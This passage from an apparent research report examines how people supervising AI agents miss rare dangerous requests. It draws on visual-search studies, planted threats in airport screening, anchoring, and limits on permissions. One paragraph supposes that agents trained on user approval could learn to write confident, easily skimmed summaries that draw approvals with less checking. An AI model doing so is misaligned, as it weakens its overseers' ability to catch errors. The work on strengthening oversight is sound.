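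Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did all three kinds of task both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

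This is good evidence that earlier checks save time, but the experiment did not measure whether people caught more errors. The model assumes that a user who checks a step can always tell whether it is right, but in the first study people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they noticed that something was wrong but expected the agent to correct itself.

The experiment also compared the model's timetable only with a single check at the end, so evenly spaced checks might have worked just as well. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, so checks were far more useful than they would be with a reliable agent.

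A timetable that saves time may still be poor at preventing harm. The model gives two mistakes the same weight if they take equally long to redo, even if one sends an email to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

### Why people miss rare errors

As an agent improves, a larger share of checks finds nothing wrong, which can itself make people worse at noticing errors. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues were the first to study how the frequency of targets affects visual search. In their 2005 experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

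Psychologists have several explanations for why people miss rare targets, and all may be partly right. People who rarely find a target may stop searching sooner, they may demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or their attention may wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and consider wandering attention the main cause, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

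Some misses happen because people get used to answering "nothing there" and press the button too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that letting people correct their last answer removes these slips in easy searches but does not solve the problem in difficult ones. Someone who has approved 99 harmless requests in a row could easily make the same slip on the next one.

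People are also more likely to miss kinds of target they rarely see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a user who often refuses an agent's unnecessary purchases might still overlook its first attempt to send private data to a stranger.

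The obvious remedies have mostly failed. In 2007, Wolfe's group tested seven changes, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven improved the detection of rare targets. In that one, the researchers inserted bursts of images in which targets were common, and told people after each of these images whether they had been right. But with this change, people also reported more targets that weren't there.

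### Planting known errors

Many airports already raise the apparent number of threats with software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or other weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the weapon, the software reveals that it was fictional (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, European Union rules require screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum to have more training and pass a test before they return to work.

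Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fictional threats. They might catch a smaller share of real ones, because some fictional threats are easy to recognise as fictional. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of the images, and 34% of the sample showed a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to look for these signs, the system trains them to find fictional threats rather than real ones.

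The best evidence that planted targets help people find real ones comes from simpler tasks. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one of their four experiments, 81 students searched 150 ordinary displays, 30 of which contained a target, once with nothing added and once with 50 extra displays that always contained a target. The extra displays raised the share of targets found in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

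The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. Detection of the letter that appeared in 80% of the planted displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the rise for the other letter was small enough to be chance. In an earlier experiment, people got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain the difference.

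Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they took the extra labour into account. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Chen and Howe asked whether it would be better for one person to read each image and spend the saved time reading images with planted tumours. In a laboratory version with simple artificial images, planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. When the targets imitated tumours, people found more of them but also raised more false alarms, and they seemed no better at telling tumours from harmless spots. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

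Each experiment had only 14 initial readers, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The experiments also compared planted targets with a second reader, not with one reader working alone, so planting errors could still be worthwhile where there is no money for a second reviewer.

Airport screeners have had better results. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which trained screeners found more weapons during a burst of frequent threats. The improvement lasted after threats became rare again, though Chen and Howe note that such effects usually fade within a few dozen images. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection at airports that had adopted fictional threats than at those that had not. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified.

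Planted requests might help people who supervise AI agents, but judging a written request is a different task from finding a shape in a picture. Anthropic's testers each saw only one planted command, which is enough to measure a catch rate but probably not enough to change what people expect.

A company that tried this would have to decide how many dangerous requests to plant. If one real request in 100 is dangerous, adding ten planted ones for every 100 real ones raises the dangerous share to 10%. Raising it to 50% would take 98 planted requests, which would almost double the number the reviewer has to check. If reviewers tire as Turan assumes, the extra requests could cancel the benefit.

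False vetoes could also outweigh the benefit. Suppose planting raised the catch rate from 70% to 79%, roughly the improvement for the letter that Becker's group planted most often. If 100 of 10,000 requests were dangerous, the reviewer would stop nine more of them. But if the false veto rate also rose by one percentage point, the reviewer would refuse 99 more sound requests. That could be worthwhile if the dangerous actions would destroy data and a refusal delays work by a minute, but not if both only waste time.

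The airport and laboratory results also suggest that planted requests should cover many kinds of danger, including rare ones, and fit the agent's task. A request to delete a company's database while the agent is correcting a letter would be as out of place as the gun on the purse. The system should also tell the person that the request was planted as soon as they have answered it. This would partly meet Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures, because the person would know that the agent had not made the mistake.

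### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

People are more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own, a tendency called anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers record their own decision first. In a milder version, reviewers choose whether and when to see the machine's answer.

In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians wrote down their own answers before seeing the AI's, but they still gave up about a third of the right answers that the AI contradicted. The experiment cannot show whether answering first helped, because no group saw the AI's answer first.

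The method takes time because the reviewer has to do much of the work the machine was supposed to save. This would remove most of the reason for using the machine for a decision that comes up several hundred times a day, but a few extra minutes are acceptable for a single operation or a large payment. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI, which matters most where users can turn the feature off.

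Applying the method to AI agents is harder because a user can't predict every action an agent will propose. The nearest equivalent is for the user to state in advance what the agent may do. But Yan's participants sometimes approved the kinds of action they had just said an agent should never take. Such a statement seems more useful when software can apply it. In the tests of coding agents, automated reviewers made better decisions when they had an explicit list of what the user had authorised.

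### Limiting what a wrongly approved action can do

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents work too fast and produce too much for anyone to supervise properly. A supervisor has to follow the agent's plans, its use of other software and its intermediate results as it works, often while doing their own task. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median time to judge a request was 16 seconds. At that rate, judging 500 requests would take more than two hours.

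Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could make the problem worse, though they have not observed this. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, they may train agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then approve more while checking less.

The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user must keep in mind. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced users of Claude Code shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent, which may be an example of such adaptation.

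If reviewers will miss many errors whatever designers do, it makes sense to reduce the harm that each missed error can cause. With a base rate b, a catch rate c and an average harm L from each wrong action that the reviewer approves, the expected harm per proposal is

b × (1 − c) × L

Halving L therefore prevents as much harm as halving the share of errors that the reviewer misses. Halving that share for Anthropic's testers would mean raising their catch rate for dangerous commands from 13.6% to 56.8%. Planting targets raised detection by less than ten percentage points in the experiment with 81 students.

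Narrow permissions reduce L most directly. If an agent can change only a copy of a database, it cannot delete the original even if the user approves the deletion. In the supplier invoice example, software could have let the agent send the auditor totals but no files, so the user's mistaken approval would not have released the invoice rows.

The drawback is that the agent can do less, or must ask for more permissions as it works. These requests may tire users, who may then grant broad permissions, as many users of Claude Code already have.

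Making actions reversible lets the agent work more freely. Software can keep old versions of files, move deleted messages to a folder instead of erasing them, or group related actions so that a user can undo them together. But someone still has to notice the mistake, and information that the agent has disclosed can't be taken back.

Delaying an action before it takes effect gives people time to change their minds. While a deletion is on hold, a colleague may ask where the files have gone, or the user may notice the mistake from the agent's later work. Nobody has to watch constantly, as long as someone can cancel the action. Forcing a reviewer to wait before answering is a different measure, and it did not help people find rare targets.

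Waiting a day to act on old files usually does no harm, but delay can be very harmful when the proposed action is urgent, as it would have been for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado if their target had really been a missile.
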